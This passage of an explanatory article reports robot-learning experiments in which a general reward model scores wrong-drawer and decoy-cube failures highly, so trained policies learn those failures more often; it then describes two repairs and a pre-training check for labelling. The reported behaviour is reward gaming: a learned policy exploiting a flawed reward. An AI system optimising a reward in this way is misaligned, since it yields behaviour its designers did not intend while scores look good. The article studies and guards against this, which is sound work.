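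ROBOMETER's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all episodes, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every episode had the average score for its type and β were 0.5, the formula would raise the share of successes from 17% to 30% and of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the share of failures that achieve little would fall. Weaker penalties can give worse results. In a related experiment, where training steered the policy by choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, one run with ROBOMETER's reward cut successes from 12 of 64 to 4 and raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54.

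The formula also correctly predicted the results of a second task before training. The robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the correct cube. The team compared ROBOMETER's average scores for those two outcomes and predicted that training would favor the decoy in one of three arrangements. After training, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

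Luo and colleagues tried two repairs. The first needs a simulator but no labels. After each episode, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored them with ROBOMETER, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of the real trials and succeeded in 18.3%. This repair can't be used on stored recordings of real robots, because the objects in them can't be put back.

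The second repair uses labels and suits recorded episodes better than the first does. The team trained a small classifier on 384 episodes labeled as success or failure, three quarters of which came from policies trained in earlier experiments. The next table shows changes in percentage points relative to a different starting policy.

| Reward during practice | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
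| ROBOMETER | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| ROBOMETER multiplied by classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Adding ROBOMETER to the classifier brought no measurable improvement. The simulator supplied the 384 labels, but a person taking ten seconds per label could provide them in about 64 minutes. For this short task, an hour spent labelling the robot's own behaviour could therefore have been more useful than a general reward model trained on over a million episodes.

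These experiments all used online practice. A policy trained offline can learn to open the wrong drawer only if the stored episodes include similar behavior, as they often do in large mixed stores. DeepMind's recordings include many episodes with the wrong block. Weighted imitation has the same weakness, because a confident movement towards the wrong object can get full weight.

### When to stop labelling

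A rising success rate is not enough reason to stop, and neither is a low error on old test episodes. The team needs to know how the reward model scores the failures of its current policy. Luo and colleagues turn their formula into a check that takes place before training:

1. Run the current policy once on a fixed set of starting positions. They used between 120 and 512 episodes.
2. Watch each episode and record whether it was a success, an action on the wrong object or another failure.
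3. Compute the average predicted reward for each group.
4. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they could replace, repair the reward before training on it.

The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and the team made seven of them before training. The check also works on real video. In the starting policy's 120 real trials, ROBOMETER scored wrong-drawer failures higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34), and the average across all trials was 0.10.

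A team can extend the check to every kind of failure it sees, such as drops and near misses, and use the total reward the policy will receive instead of a single final score. Watching 120 episodes of 20 seconds each takes 40 minutes. Nobody has tested the check on offline reinforcement learning, where the policy can't freely exchange one outcome for another, so the team should also count each kind of failure again after training.

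Comparing wrong-object failures before and after training takes far more trials than most robot studies run. On the real robot, these failures rose from 8% to 24%. In 12 trials, that would mean about one failure before training and three after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Labelling can pause when no kind of failure gets a higher reward than the episodes it could replace, and none has become more common since the last round. This applies only while the reward is used in the same way. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a reward model needs to be more faithful the harder a policy optimises against it. A model good enough to weight demonstrations may need another round of labels before it can be used for reinforcement learning, and another if the policy trains for much longer or meets new objects.
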